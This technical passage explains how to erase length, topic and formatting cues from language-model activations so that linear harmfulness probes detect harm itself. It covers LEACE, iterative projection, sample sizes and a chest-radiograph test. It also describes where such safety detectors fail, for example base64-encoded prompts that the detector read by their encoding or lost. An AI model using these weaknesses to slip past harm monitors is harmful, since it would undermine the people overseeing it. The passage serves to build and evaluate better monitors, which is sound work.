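AdvBench and Alpaca, two widely used datasets, are an extreme case. Llorente-Saguer (2026) found in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca prompts. The formula gives an AUROC of 0.9995 for that character alone, consistent with the paper's figure of more than 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from every prompt before recording activations. An eraser would have worked poorly here because the label for "ends in punctuation" almost coincides with the label for harm.

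Length is sometimes a much weaker predictor. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied harmfulness scores that a classifier computes from a model's attention weights. On the paper's prompts, a classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.62. If lengths are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, 0.62 means the class averages differ by only 0.43 standard deviations. There is little reason to erase length from such data. On Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection data, by contrast, length and position in the conversation did nearly as well as the probes.

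The same experiments by Luo and colleagues contained another shortcut. They disguised prompts with simple encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, their score had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, but character entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses the available characters, reached 0.997 to 1.000 without any access to the model. When they encoded both classes, their score's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, so the score had evidently been detecting the encoding. Each nuisance therefore needs its own test, because a length baseline near 0.5 rules out only length.

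The baseline classifier should also be flexible enough to find non-monotonic patterns. Suppose that every harmful prompt has 40 to 60 tokens, while half of the benign prompts are shorter and half are longer. Ranking prompts by length gives an AUROC of 0.5, but a classifier that uses three length bins separates the classes perfectly.

### Measuring which cue the probe follows

A strong baseline shows that a shortcut is available. It doesn't show that the probe takes it, because harm may be just as easy to read from the activations. To find out, a developer can train the probe on prompts where length and harm agree and test it on prompts where they conflict:

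| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Training, labelled "harmful" | Test |
| Short | Test | Training, labelled "benign" |

Let $m_1$ be the average score of the long benign prompts and $m_2$ the average score of the short harmful ones, where the score is the log-odds of harm. The quantity

$$D = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{2}$$

is positive if the probe follows length and negative if it follows harm.

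A simple model of the activations predicts $D$. Suppose that length shifts the mean activation by $+a$ for long prompts and $-a$ for short ones, and that harm shifts it by $+b$ or $-b$. The training classes then have means $a+b$ and $-(a+b)$. A probe that points along the difference between them has weights proportional to $a+b$. Long benign prompts have the mean $a-b$, so up to a scale factor their average score is

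$$(a+b)^\top(a-b) = \lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2$$

Short harmful prompts average the negative of this, so $D = \lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2$. The probe follows whichever property moves the activations further. In the example with the cat names and forged prescriptions, the list-and-length coordinate shifts by 3 and the harm coordinate by 1, so $D = 9 - 1 = 8$, which is the score of the harmless request for a week of dinners.

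The term $\lVert a \rVert^2$ depends only on length, so we can treat it as the strength of that feature and predict the outcome of a contest between two features by subtracting one strength from the other. If the activations vary more in some directions than in others, the strength becomes $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each of the four cells. On real activations the prediction is only approximate, because the effects of two properties do not add exactly and a trained probe does not point exactly along the difference in means.

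The developer can estimate $a$ by averaging over all four cells with equal weight, so that harm cancels out of the comparison between long and short prompts. This requires long benign and short harmful prompts, which are also required for the eraser. A developer who has enough of these prompts may prefer to add them to the probe's training data and check whether the shortcut disappears without erasure.

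### Encoding length, topic and formatting

The way a developer encodes a nuisance determines which directions the eraser deletes:

| Nuisance | Encoding | Directions deleted | What a linear probe may still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Token count | 1 | Curved effects of length |
| Length | Logarithm of the token count | 1 | Curved effects of log length |
| Length | $k$ bins | Up to $k-1$ | Differences within a bin |
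| Topic | $k$ categories | Up to $k-1$ | Differences within a category |
| Formatting | $m$ yes-or-no flags | Up to $m$ | Combinations of flags |

Erasing the token count removes one direction from the activations, and erasing its logarithm generally removes a different one. Suppose that prompts of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens are equally common. Their average length is 370 tokens, so the three groups enter the cross-covariance with weights of −360, −270 and +630. The erased direction then mostly reflects the difference between the longest prompts and all the others, and barely reflects the difference between 10 tokens and 100. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are −1, 0 and +1, so the direction reflects the difference between the shortest and longest prompts. Rescaling the token count, for example by measuring it in hundreds, multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves the eraser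 unchanged.

Neither number captures a curved effect, because erasure with a numeric label only stops linear prediction of that number. To see what that misses, let $z$ be −1 for short prompts, 0 for medium and +1 for long, all equally common, and let the activation be

$$x = (z,\; z^2)$$

The cross-covariance with $z$ is $(2/3, 0)$, so the eraser deletes the first coordinate and leaves the second, which is 0 for medium-length prompts and 1 for the rest. If most harmful prompts are of medium length, a linear probe can still use length to find them. Encoding length as three bins solves this, because the bin means $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ differ along two directions and the eraser deletes both.

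Erasing length bins makes the average activation the same in every bin, but activations may still change with length inside a bin. A developer can erase both the bins and log length, which removes one more direction. Using more bins also leaves fewer prompts in each, and if a bin holds almost no harmful prompts or almost no benign ones, membership in that bin nearly determines the harm label. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of erasing sensitive attributes from image embeddings, He, Li and colleagues (2026) required at least 50 examples in the fitting data for every combination of attribute and task label. The same minimum would be reasonable for each combination of length bin and harm label.

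Topic labels usually come from a classifier or from the dataset's own categories, and some of them will be wrong. Random errors do little damage. Suppose that a classifier wrongly assigns a topic to a fraction $e_0$ of the prompts that lack it and misses it in a fraction $e_1$ of the prompts that have it, regardless of anything else about the prompt. The cross-covariance with the noisy label $\tilde z$ is

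$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde z) = (1 - e_0 - e_1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, z)$$

The vector gets shorter but keeps its direction, so with enough prompts the eraser stays the same. Errors that depend on harm are more serious. If a classifier tends to put harmful cooking questions under "chemistry", the average activation of its chemistry group shifts towards harm, and so does the deleted direction.

Formatting works best as several flags, such as one each for lists, code blocks and headings, because each may have its own direction. Erasing these flags equalises the average activations for each flag but not for every combination of flags. A coordinate that is high only when a prompt contains either a list or code, but not both, can be uncorrelated with both flags, in which case the eraser leaves it in place. Treating every combination of four flags as its own category would prevent this, but it would remove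 up to 15 directions instead of 4.

All the nuisance columns should go into one eraser. Suppose that the cross-covariance with the activations is $(1,0)$ for length and $(1,1)$ for topic, and that a developer fits two orthogonal erasers separately on the original activations, then applies the length eraser first. This changes the topic's cross-covariance from $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$. The topic eraser still removes the direction $(1,1)$, which leaves $(-0.5, 0.5)$, so a linear classifier can still predict the topic. Fitting the second eraser on the output of the first also avoids this problem.

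With four length bins, log length, ten topics and four formatting flags, the combined eraser deletes at most $3 + 1 + 9 + 4 = 17$ directions.

### Choosing the layer, token and pooling

A probe can use a vector pooled from the whole prompt instead of the last token's vector. Mean pooling averages the token vectors, and max pooling takes each coordinate's largest value across tokens. The eraser's guarantee covers only the vectors whose cross-covariance with the nuisance it was fitted to remove.

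Llorente-Saguer shows how different these vectors can be. The study fitted harm directions in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. For the four instruction-tuned models, it compared last-token and max-pooled activations from the same layer, both with the prompt inside the model's chat template (the markers that show where the user's message starts and ends). The two harm directions lay about 73° apart on average. Llorente-Saguer then deleted the last-token harm direction from three kinds of activations and fitted a new harm direction to each:

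| Activations | Change in harm AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token, chat template | Fell by 0.19 to 0.40 |
| Max-pooled, chat template | At most 0.020 in size |
| Max-pooled, raw prompt | At most 0.010 in size |

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the last-token AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.601. For max-pooled activations, the same deletion made almost no difference.

These are harm directions, and the study did not measure directions for length or topic. If those differ between the two kinds of activations by a similar angle, an orthogonal eraser fitted on the wrong kind would remove little of the nuisance, because deleting a direction 73° away from a vector leaves $\sin 73° = 96\%$ of its length. Even so, a harm direction fitted on one kind of activation had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on the other, so a mismatched eraser might remove part of the nuisance and look as though it worked.

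Pooling can also create length information. Suppose a coordinate's values are independent across tokens and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No single token's value depends on the prompt's length, but the largest value averages about 1.5 over 10 tokens, 2.5 over 100 and 3.2 over 1,000. Max pooling therefore makes the coordinate's mean depend on length, so an eraser for a max-pooled probe must come after pooling. With mean pooling, the order does not matter for a fixed eraser, because the average of the erased vectors equals the erased average. The developer should still fit the eraser on the averages, because fitting it on individual tokens would give a 1,000-token prompt 100 times the weight of a 10-token prompt.

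The input format also affects detection. With last-token activations and no erasure, Llorente-Saguer measured an average true-positive rate of 69.3% at a 1% false-positive rate for raw prompts and 90.8% with the chat template. One likely reason is that the template ends every prompt with the same marker, so the last token no longer varies with the prompt's final word, although its activation can still carry information about the prompt's formatting.

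The best layer also depends on the pooling. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, the study selected layer 20 for max-pooled activations and layer 12 for last-token ones, both with the chat template. It chose each layer by AUROC on prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, the same two sources that had supplied the fitting data. This rule can favour the layer where the two sources differ most in style, which is a drawback for a developer concerned about shortcuts. Choosing the layer after erasure reduces that risk for the nuisances the developer has labelled. Including prompts from other sources in the selection data would help with unlabelled ones.

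An eraser fitted on one version of a model may also not work on another. In three of the four model families, a harm direction fitted on the base model lost at most 0.010 AUROC when applied to the instruction-tuned model. In Gemma 3, instruction tuning rotated the harm direction by 73°. The base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 75.1% for the instruction-tuned model's direction. A nuisance direction could move in the same way, so a developer should refit the eraser after every model update.

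### How many prompts the eraser needs

The eraser makes the group means exactly equal on the prompts used to fit it. On new prompts the means still differ, because the developer estimated the deleted direction from a limited sample. He et al. derive the size of this error for a yes-or-no nuisance in whitened coordinates, where the activations have a variance of about 1 in every direction within each group.

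Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the group means and $\hat\delta = \delta + \xi$ the estimate, where $\xi$ is sampling error. With $n$ prompts, a share $p$ of which have the nuisance, each coordinate of $\xi$ has a variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$. If $\hat P$ is the projection onto $\hat\delta$, the eraser leaves

$$(I - \hat P)\,\delta = -(I - \hat P)\,\xi$$

because it deletes $\hat\delta$ completely. For activations with $d$ coordinates, the squared length of what remains is about

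$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

The strength of the original nuisance does not appear in this expression, as long as it is large compared with the sampling error. The remaining difference grows with the number of coordinates and shrinks with the number of prompts. For normally distributed groups, a linear score aligned with it would have an AUROC of

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}}\right)$$

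He and colleagues treat this as a rough upper reference, because a real classifier also has to estimate the remaining direction from its own data. For a nuisance present in half of the prompts, the formula gives these values:

| Fitting prompts | 768 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 20,000 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 500,000 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

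Fitting the eraser takes more prompts when the nuisance is rare. If only 5% of prompts contain code, it takes about five times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy as it would with an even split.

The formula roughly matches the image experiments. He and colleagues used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from 768-coordinate embeddings of celebrity photographs. Judging by their data splits, they fitted the eraser on about 93,000 images, for which the formula gives an AUROC of 0.55 if half the images have the attribute. On new images, linear classifiers recovered the erased attributes with an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the embedding model.

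Harmfulness datasets are often small, but the eraser does not need harm labels. A program can label length and formatting in any collection of prompts, so a developer can fit the eraser on many more prompts than the probe is trained on. The collection still has to resemble the prompts the probe will be used on, and its mix of harmful and benign prompts affects which direction the eraser deletes. The developer could also fit the eraser on benign prompts alone.

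Memory is rarely an obstacle, because a program can update the means and covariances for *LEACE* as each prompt goes through the model. For 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix takes about 134 megabytes in double precision, however many prompts are used.

LEACE has a further problem when there are fewer prompts than coordinates. A regression with that many coordinates can normally fit any set of labels perfectly, so LEACE's estimate of the nuisance equals the true label for every fitting prompt. LEACE then changes the activations of these prompts exactly as Oracle LEACE would. On new prompts the estimate is noisy, and the activations change by a different amount. A probe trained on the fitting prompts would therefore learn from activations unlike those it is later applied to. Training the probe on separate prompts avoids this mismatch. Mean Projection does not estimate the label, so it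 treats fitting prompts and new prompts alike, although the direction it deletes contains the same sampling error.

### Numerical precision and scaling

Language models usually compute activations in a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. The developer cannot recover the lost digits, but can avoid adding further error by fitting the eraser in higher precision. He et al. ran all their eraser and covariance computations in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits.

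LEACE is particularly sensitive to rounding errors because whitening magnifies the directions in which activations vary least. Suppose the variance in the widest direction is 100 million times the variance in the narrowest. Single precision keeps about seven digits, so rounding errors in the large entries of the covariance matrix can exceed the smallest variance, and whitening then magnifies those errors.

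Most probe-training code also standardizes its inputs by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardizing after erasure is safe because rescaling the coordinates by a diagonal matrix $D$ leaves the cross-covariance at $D \cdot 0 = 0$. Standardizing first is also safe if the developer fits the eraser on the standardized activations. With LEACE, both orders give the same result, because LEACE's change is the smallest under every inner-product distance, including the one that rescaling produces.

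Fitting the eraser on one scale and applying it on another is a mistake because it can leave some of the cross-covariance in place. Suppose the cross-covariance is $(1,1)$ and standardization divides the second coordinate by 10, so the cross-covariance becomes $(1, 0.1)$. An orthogonal eraser fitted on the old scale removes only the component along $(1,1)$ and leaves $(0.45, -0.45)$.

Erasure can also leave a coordinate with almost no variance, like the second coordinate in the running example, which LEACE sets to zero for every prompt. If rounding errors of $10^{-16}$ remain there, standardization enlarges them to a standard deviation of 1, and they may still be related to the nuisance. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation we divide by prevents this enlargement.

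Some pipelines also divide each activation by its norm. This has to happen before the eraser is fitted, because the division is nonlinear and can undo the erasure. Suppose every long prompt has the activation $(1, 0)$, while half of the short prompts have $(1, 2)$ and half have $(1, -2)$. Both groups average $(1, 0)$. After the division, long prompts still average $(1, 0)$, but short ones average $(0.45, 0)$.

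### Applying the frozen eraser

Applying the stored map to a new prompt does not require its length, topic or formatting label. An alternative, post-hoc orthogonalization, needs the true nuisance labels for every new item, as He and colleagues note, because it subtracts the part of each embedding that a regression predicts from those labels.

The developer freezes the map instead of refitting it on incoming traffic. Refitting could give the same prompt different scores on different days, and someone who sent enough prompts could influence what the eraser deletes. However, the frozen map covers only the kinds of prompts in the fitting data. An eraser fitted on prompts of 10 to 300 tokens is not guaranteed to remove length information from the activations of a 5,000-token document, because length may affect those activations in other directions.

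The threshold has to be set using probe scores computed after erasure, since erasure changes their scale, and using benign prompts that resemble real traffic. Luo and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts from one dataset, and it flagged 5.7% of other benign prompts from the same dataset. When they set it to flag 1% and applied it to prompts from JailbreakBench, it flagged none of them. Their detector used attention weights and no eraser, but a probe trained on erased activations faces the same risk if its threshold comes from a single dataset.

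## When erasing a nuisance also removes evidence of harm

An eraser deletes the direction in which the activations vary with the nuisance label, and that direction may also contain evidence of harm. This happens when the nuisance is more common in harmful prompts in the fitting data, when the model represents harm and the nuisance along similar directions, or when the nuisance is part of what makes a request harmful, as the topic of weapons can be. Collecting more balanced data fixes the first problem but not the other two.

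### When most long prompts are harmful

In the running example, $x_1 = y + \varepsilon_1$ carried harm and $x_2 = 2z + \varepsilon_2$ carried length, and half of the prompts of each length were harmful. Suppose instead that 90% of the long prompts and 10% of the short ones are harmful, with equal numbers of each length. The label-nuisance association is the difference between these rates, $\beta = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, which here is also the correlation between $y$ and $z$.

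Length still affects only $x_2$. But long prompts are now mostly harmful, so they have a higher average $x_1$ as well, and the cross-covariance with length changes from $(0, 2)$ to $(0.8, 2)$. A probe trained after erasure must give this direction no weight:

$$0.8\,w_1 + 2\,w_2 = 0$$

Up to scale, the only harm score that satisfies this is $s = x_1 - 0.4x_2$. LEACE and Mean Projection both give this score because they leave only one dimension. Without erasure, linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear classifier from class means and covariances, gives $s = x_1 + 0.66x_2$.

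The table compares both scores with $x_1$ alone, which is what remains if the developer deletes only $x_2$. The training-like data have the same association between length and harmfulness as the fitting data, the decorrelated data have none, and in the reversed data 10% of long prompts and 90% of short ones are harmful.

| Eraser | Score | AUROC, training-like | AUROC, decorrelated | AUROC, reversed |
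|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x_1 + 0.66x_2$ | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| LEACE | $x_1 - 0.4x_2$ | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Deletes only $x_2$ | $x_1$ | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With LEACE, the probe does better than the ordinary probe once the association between length and harm disappears, but much worse while it holds. Its score of 0.97 on reversed data is misleading because the probe now rates shorter prompts as more harmful, and most harmful prompts in that data are short. A developer who tested only on reversed data would conclude that erasure had worked extremely well.

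The average LEACE score in each group shows where the errors come from:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Short | 1.8 | −0.2 |

Linear guardedness requires long and short prompts to have the same average score. Since 90% of long prompts are harmful, the probe must subtract almost as much for length as it adds for harm. Harmful long prompts then score 0.2 and harmless long prompts score -1.8, so long prompts average $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times (-1.8) = 0$. Short prompts also average 0.

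As a result, harmful long prompts score only 0.4 higher on average than benign short ones, while the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 1.1. The AUROC for these pairs is 0.60. They make up $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of all harmful-benign pairs in the training-like data, so they largely determine the overall AUROC. Harmful short prompts and benign long ones are separated with an AUROC of 0.99, but those pairs make up only 1% of the total. In the reversed data the two percentages swap.

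The damage grows slowly at first as $\beta$ increases. With the same two coordinates, the AUROC after LEACE on training-like data is 0.92 when $\beta$ is 0, 0.91 at 0.2, 0.83 at 0.5, 0.66 at 0.8 and 0.54 at 0.95.

### Splitting the cross-covariance

He and colleagues split the cross-covariance into a part that exists within each harm label and a part that runs through the label. Code both labels as 1 or 0, which halves the covariances in the running example without changing their direction. Let $q$ be the share of harmful prompts. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the cross-covariances with length measured separately among harmful and benign prompts, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the mean activations of those two groups, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ the share of each that is long. Then

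$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = \underbrace{q\,c_1 + (1-q)\,c_0}_{\text{within labels}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)(\ell_1 - \ell_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)}_{\text{through the harm label}}$$

The developer wants to delete the within-label part, which describes how activations vary with length among equally harmful prompts. The other part points along $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, the difference between the mean activations of harmful and benign prompts. This part is zero only if the two classes have the same share of long prompts or the same mean activation.

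In the example, the within-label part is $(0, 0.36)$. The part that runs through the harm label is

$$0.25 \times 0.8 \times (2, 3.2) = (0.4, 0.64)$$

This second vector is about twice as long as the first, so it contributes most of the direction that LEACE deletes. A developer who has both labels can make the same comparison before erasing anything.

The split also shows how conditional leakage can occur even when length and harm are not associated. Suppose a coordinate rises with length among harmful prompts and falls with length by the same amount among benign ones. If the classes are equally common, $c_1$ and $c_0$ cancel, and an eraser fitted on the total covariance does not change the coordinate. Length can still be predicted from the coordinate once the harm label is known. He et al. prove that LEACE leaves conditional leakage within at least one label whenever $c_1$ and $c_0$ are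 nonzero and do not lie on the same line, because LEACE deletes only one direction.

### Why better erasure cannot resolve the conflict

Ideally, a harm score would have the same average for long and short harmful prompts, and likewise for long and short benign ones. He and colleagues prove that no linear score of a guarded representation can meet this condition and still separate harmful from benign prompts on average, if the labels are associated. The proof needs only averages:

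1. Let $g_1$ be the average score of harmful prompts, whether long or short, and $g_0$ the average score of benign ones.
2. If a share $\pi_1$ of long prompts is harmful, long prompts have an average score of $g_0 + \pi_1(g_1 - g_0)$. Short prompts, of which a share $\pi_0$ is harmful, average $g_0 + \pi_0(g_1 - g_0)$.
3. These averages differ by $(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(g_1 - g_0) = \beta(g_1 - g_0)$.
4. Linear guardedness makes the averages equal, so $\beta(g_1 - g_0) = 0$.
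5. Since $\beta$ is not zero, $g_1 = g_0$, and the score does not separate the classes on average.

These steps hold for any number of coordinates, any shape of distribution and any eraser formula. A probe that still separates harm once guardedness holds must therefore score long and short prompts differently within at least one harm label. In the running example, it subtracts points for length. The within-label covariance between the LEACE score and length is −0.144, which exactly cancels the 0.144 that comes from the harm label.

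Deleting only $x_2$ avoids the conflict because it does not achieve guardedness. Long prompts still average 0.8 on $x_1$ and short ones −0.8. A linear classifier can still guess length from $x_1$, but only because long prompts are harmful more often in these data.

Nonlinear erasure has the same problem. If the erased activations are independent of length, any score that contains information about harm must depend on length among prompts with the same harm label. The argument is the same, but it uses the full distribution of scores instead of their average. Research on fair classification had already established this incompatibility for groups with different outcome rates. He et al. respond by changing the target of erasure. Their variant, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the within-label covariance.

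### Estimating the loss before erasure

The same reasoning leads to a formula for the loss. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four combinations of harm and length. Let $\Delta_1$ be the distance between the average harmful and benign scores among long prompts, in standard deviations, and $\Delta_0$ the same distance among short prompts. Each follows from the AUROC within that length group:

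$$\Delta = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

Guardedness then forces the benign long prompts to differ from the benign short ones by $\delta = \pi_0\Delta_0 - \pi_1\Delta_1$. For pairs of different length, the formula predicts

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{harmful long, benign short}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta_1 + \delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{harmful short, benign long}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta_0 - \delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

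If harm is equally easy to detect at both lengths, the two numerators become $(1-\beta)\Delta$ and $(1+\beta)\Delta$. When the association is near 1, the AUROC for pairs that follow it therefore falls to about chance. The overall AUROC is the average across all four types of pair, weighted by how common each type is.

For the running example, the ordinary probe has an AUROC of 0.88 within each length group, so $\Delta$ is 1.67. With $\beta = 0.8$, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.59 for long harmful prompts against short benign ones and 0.65 overall. The true values after LEACE are 0.60 and 0.66. The predictions are slightly low because the formula keeps the same-length AUROCs at 0.88, while erasure raises them to 0.91.

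### A test on chest radiographs

He and colleagues tested this effect on CANDID-PTX, a dataset of 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The classifier had to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. Pneumothorax corresponds to harm in the running example, and the tube to length. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the association was 0.77.

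RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest radiographs, turned each image into 768 numbers. The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, fitting LEACE and a logistic regression for pneumothorax on images of other patients. Erasing tube information with LEACE lowered the regression's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731, a loss of 0.176 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.192). With two other image models, the losses were 0.169 and 0.170.

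As the theory predicts, most of the loss (73%) came from comparisons between images that differed in tube status. The AUROC for separating images with both pneumothorax and a tube from images with neither fell from 0.949 to 0.614 after erasure. For pneumothorax without a tube, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808. Erasure therefore made treated cases harder to detect than untreated ones, although they had been easier to detect before.

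Using only measurements made before erasure, the formula predicted a loss of 0.146 from pairs that differed in tube status, but the measured loss was 0.128. The formula overestimated the loss because the eraser did not fully equalise the group means for new patients. A version that used same-group AUROCs measured after erasure and accounted for the remaining difference in means came within 0.002 of the measured loss. That correction requires test results, so it cannot improve the advance estimate.

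Part of the original 0.907 came from a shortcut. Scores from the ordinary pneumothorax classifier predicted the presence of a tube with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.886 for the true diagnosis, so the classifier had learned something about tubes beyond their link to the disease. A developer would want erasure to remove that information. But the fall from 0.886 to 0.808 was measured only on images without tubes, where tubes could not have helped the classifier, so erasure must also have removed some evidence of the disease itself.

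These test images had the same association as the fitting images, so the experiment corresponds to the training-like column of the running example. It does not measure what would happen in a hospital where tubes and diagnoses were unrelated. It also covers only one pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Harmfulness probes use a language model's activations, whose geometry may differ.

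The larger experiment by He and colleagues, on the celebrity photographs, suggests that weak associations cause little loss. It covered 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with associations from 0 to 0.68. The loss from pairs of images that differed in the erased attribute averaged 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the image model. In the third of attribute pairs with the strongest associations (0.23 on average), the loss was 0.031 to 0.039. The advance estimate was off by about 0.003 on average, while a regression that used only the strength of the association was off by 0.014.

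Harmfulness datasets can have far stronger associations than these. For final punctuation in AdvBench and Alpaca, $\beta$ is close to 1.

### When erasure improves a text representation

Removing information about a text's source can also help. Text embeddings are vectors meant to place documents with similar content close together, but differences in source or language often dominate the distances between these vectors. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to erase the source from embeddings of a mixed collection of congressional bill summaries and newspaper articles, then grouped the documents into 21 clusters. After erasure, the clusters matched the documents' policy topics better for all ten embedding models. For the model with the highest final score, cluster purity, which measures how far each cluster contains a single topic, rose from 0.380 to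 0.549.

In one multilingual search task, a document's counterpart in another language ranked first 18% of the time before the researchers erased language information and 83% of the time afterward. Performance on unrelated benchmarks did not fall.

The search data suited erasure because they contained many pairs of documents about the same event or court case in different languages or from different sources, so content was only weakly associated with the erased attribute. Erasure may also help a harmfulness probe less than it helped clustering and search. Those methods compare whole vectors, so irrelevant variation always affects them, whereas a trained probe can give a coordinate zero weight. Fan and colleagues also warn that LEACE may distort content that depends on the erased attribute.

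### How repeated projection can remove the task

Iterative nullspace projection can cause more damage than LEACE when the labels are correlated. In the running example with $\beta = 0.8$, the best linear regression for length gives $x_1$ about 0.29 times the weight of $x_2$, because harm helps predict length. Deleting that direction leaves one dimension, in which long prompts still have a higher average than short ones. A second round deletes this dimension too, leaving nothing for the harm probe. When harm and length were unrelated, the regression used only $x_2$, and the procedure stopped after one round with $x_1$ intact.

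Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a nuisance classifier can use task information even when it doesn't need it. They assume that the nuisance and the task occupy separate coordinates, and that the nuisance coordinates alone separate the nuisance labels perfectly. For example, if the examples nearest to a support vector machine's boundary lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, with the nuisance in the first coordinate and the task in the second, a boundary based on the first coordinate alone is at a distance of 1 from them. Using both coordinates equally increases the distance to $\sqrt{2}$, so the classifier uses both, although the first alone already gives 100% accuracy. The first projection then deletes a direction that combines both coordinates, which mixes nuisance and task information.

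To test this, the researchers trained classifiers not to use the nuisance by giving each one only examples with the same value of it, then froze them. Removing the nuisance properly should barely change their accuracy.

In one synthetic test, the task was to detect number words in a sentence, and the nuisance was the sentence's length. Repeated projection eventually reduced task accuracy to chance (50%) at every level of correlation between the task label and the nuisance, and sooner when the correlation was higher. On MultiNLI, the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the nuisance was the presence of negation words. Accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. In two Twitter experiments that removed information about the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

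Stopping at the first drop in accuracy did not solve the problem. When length agreed with the task label in 80% of the synthetic sentences, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. The original classifier had not used length, so the procedure introduced the reliance it was meant to prevent.

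These tests are harsher than the proposed use, because a frozen classifier cannot adapt to the changed vectors. A probe trained after erasure can use any harm information that survives, but not what the projections deleted. Kumar and colleagues expect other methods based on probing classifiers to fail in similar ways. LEACE erases only once, so it cannot empty a large representation through repeated projections. But the one direction it deletes for a binary nuisance still partly overlaps with the harm direction whenever the nuisance and harm labels are correlated.

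### Overlapping directions

Balanced data remove the correlation, but the model may still represent harm and the nuisance along similar directions. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 along which harm shifts the activations, $v$ the corresponding vector for the nuisance, and $\rho = u^\top v$ the cosine of the angle between them. An orthogonal eraser that deletes $v$ shortens the harm vector to

$$\lVert u - \rho v \rVert = \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

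A slanted projection could delete $v$ and keep $u$ exactly as it was, at a price. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that any linear map $P$ with $Pu = u$ and $Pv = 0$ must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

To see why, write $u = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s$, where $s$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $v$. Applying $P$ removes the first term, so the second has to produce all of $u$:

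$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Ps = u$$

The map therefore turns the unit vector $s$ into a vector of length $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The bound is exact, because the map $P = u(u - \rho v)^\top/(1-\rho^2)$ reaches it. If the cosine is 1 or −1, no linear map can delete one direction and keep the other.

The table shows the consequences when the harm shift is ±1, the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the nuisance is unrelated to harm.

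| Cosine | Harm vector left by an orthogonal eraser | Least stretching needed to keep it whole | AUROC of the retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 3.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 | 0.58 |

Stretching does not improve the retrained probe, because it magnifies the noise along $s$ by the same factor as the harm signal.

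Erasure causes only part of the drop in AUROC, since an overlapping nuisance also interferes with an ordinary probe. With a length shift of ±2, as in the running example, and a cosine of 0.8, a linear discriminant probe trained without erasure has an AUROC of 0.84. Erasure lowers that to 0.80. It lowers AUROC more when the nuisance is weak, because the ordinary probe could have used the shared direction with little interference.

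Samanta and colleagues also showed the problem in a small neural network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They gave two of the features, A and B, exactly opposite directions, so both lay on the same axis. Across 30 networks, erasing B with LEACE reduced the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, about chance. It also raised the average squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.044, because deleting the axis removed A's contribution too. Each feature appeared independently of the others, so correlation between A and B cannot explain the damage to A.

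When the network learned its own directions, those for A and B were sometimes nearly opposite, with a cosine below −0.9 in 13 of 240 runs. When the researchers prevented the two features from appearing together, this rose to 116 of another 240 runs. That change also made each feature rarer, which may explain part of the increase.

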